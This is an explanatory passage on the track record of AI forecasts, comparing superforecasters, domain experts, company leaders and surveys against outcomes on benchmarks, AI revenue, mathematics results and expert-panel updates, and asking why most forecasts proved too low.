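| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One general improvement in language models led to all four results, so together they are little more evidence than a single surprise would be. If they had been independent, they would have favoured the specialists by about 65 to 1.

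Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

This result supports extrapolation less than it seems to. Many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The comparison doesn't show that extending a trend would have predicted the jump in AI scores.

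Superforecasters and specialists were both too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Neither technology had much of a record of falling costs for forecasters to extrapolate.

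### Todd's scoring of 18 months of AI forecasts

On 24 October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, reviewed a more recent set of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it a little, and anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done quite well.

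Revenue in the table is annualised, meaning the current rate of sales is scaled up to a full year. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
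| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most, so typical forecasters missed by even more. The last forecast comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, but its revenue forecast was still too low.

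Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

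Forecasters did not underestimate everything. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Todd's review is informal. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had already argued that AGI might arrive by 2030. Company leaders did worse in a project that grades the most prominent public predictions. By August 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five predictions, and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. Three of the four misses came from company leaders, who expected that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code (Dario Amodei), be smarter than any human (Elon Musk), or join the workforce as agents (Sam Altman). The two results are compatible because the ledger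 gives no credit for a prediction that comes true a year late, whereas Todd's rule of thumb does.

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that measured progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75%, meaning that a year of progress in the scenario took about 16 months in reality. The scenario was still closer to what happened than most surveys were, although many people had called it extreme.

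### What the expert panel expects

A panel that answers new questions every month should eventually provide a better test. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one such panel, LEAP, made up of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it alongside groups of superforecasters and the public.

Its early forecasts already look too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025, according to Todd's figures. Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that experts gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping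 to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030.

The panel has since raised its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's importance by 2040. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter as much as electricity, 24% that it would matter as much as farming, and 11% that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. The last two outcomes match the definition of a transformative technology, so experts gave a combined chance of about 35% that there would be one by 2040. Superforecasters changed their forecasts more than experts did and ended up with almost the same distribution.

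The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These are forecasts of when the panel will agree that AGI exists, which may differ from when AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected an early report after a reader pointed out an error involving a question of this kind, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

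The same survey asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The best system at the start of the survey managed 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Broad base rates or trends extended too slowly?

Two habits could have made AI forecasts too low. Some forecasters may have started from a broad base rate, such as how rarely any technology changes the world quickly, and given little weight to AI's own record. They would need a better reference class. Others may have used that record but projected slower progress than the past trend, in which case they would need to give more weight to how steep the trend was.

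The 2022 tournament contains some evidence of the first habit. Superforecasters expected less change than specialists did in hydrogen, carbon capture and AI. Their caution helped them on hydrogen and carbon capture but hurt them on AI, as we would expect from people who lean towards the ordinary rate of change whatever the subject. This habit can explain why superforecasters missed by more than specialists on AI, but not why the specialists missed too.

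For forecasts since 2024, the evidence points more to the second habit. An expert who expected 1.5 hours to become 3.4 by the end of 2026 was assuming a doubling time of about 216 days. That is longer than METR's slowest estimate, 196 days, if task length at 80% reliability grows as fast as at 50%. Extending that slowest trend would have given 3.7 hours, and extending the faster trend since 2024 would have given about 11.

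FrontierMath allows a more direct comparison, because two groups forecast the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey of 421 people from around the start of 2025, when AI systems had just jumped from 2% to 24% on the test. The median respondent expected 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Todd answered for LEAP several months later and expected only 32% by the end of 2026, although he was more optimistic than most of that panel.

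The 421 respondents were mostly early-career people interested in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those with longer timelines were about as accurate as those with shorter ones, so the group's success at forecasting benchmarks doesn't seem to have depended on enthusiasm about how soon AGI would arrive.

On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Epoch AI found that some respondents who explained their low forecasts had stressed how hard the test was and had not extrapolated from past scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, respondents expected 88% and the result was 80.9%. Some had reasoned that scores climb quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of an S-curve. Extending a trend can therefore produce forecasts that are too high when scores are close to their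 ceiling.

Todd's explanation of his errors also supports the second habit. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a midpoint between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also underrated how quickly scores can rise from a low level, since going from 2% to 4% on a test is a doubling, like going from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

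The error in the revenue forecasts is harder to explain by either habit. The same 421 people expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year. In proportional terms, about half of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, faster than the trend, so a forecaster who avoided both habits would still have guessed too low.

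The open problems in mathematics are also an awkward fit, because there was no trend in solved Millennium problems to extend. Todd had seen the FrontierMath scores but expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new. The forecaster Robert de Neufville made a similar judgement about his own field in 2025, when he doubted that language models were suited to forecasting, partly because they seemed bad at producing original insights. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reverses that view and reports that the performance of AI agents on one leading test is now statistically indistinguishable from that of skilled human forecasters. Both men had based their judgements on a mistaken theory of what language models could not do.

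These cases suggest that reliance on broad base rates explains much of the gap between superforecasters and specialists in 2022, and that forecasters' slowness to extend steep trends explains more of the misses since then. The second conclusion comes from a period when AI progress sped up. Forecasters who extended the steepest recent curve would overestimate progress in a period when it slowed, and no AI forecasts from such a period have been scored yet.

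### Outcomes that nobody has scored

The tests of AI forecasts cover a few years at most, and mainly capabilities and sales. Forecasts of technology costs have been tested over longer periods, but only up to 20 years. Prices and benchmark scores also don't show how a technology affects people, such as who can afford electricity when solar modules get cheaper or whose wages rise when AI improves.

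The AI surveys' forecasts about society had a mixed record. The 421 respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. The same respondents underestimated revenue that year, so we can't infer from the direction of people's errors about AI itself whether they will overestimate or underestimate its effects.

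In the 2026 LEAP survey, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over 20 years. Nobody can score these longer-term forecasts until the 2040s, and people may still disagree then about what counts as positive.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-run questions and their beliefs about risks by 2100, so we can't settle disagreements about those risks simply by trusting whoever has been most accurate so far. The next large batch of questions is due to resolve in 2030. Sarma and colleagues report that forecast dates for AGI have moved earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, but that too few forecasts have resolved to show which of these methods is well calibrated.

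AI forecasters could produce many more predictions at much lower cost, but checking long-range predictions would still mean waiting for the outcomes. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He asks whether this skill extends to conditional questions, such as how the winner would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Questions about how AI will affect poverty or democracy are also conditional, because the answers depend on what governments and companies do with it.
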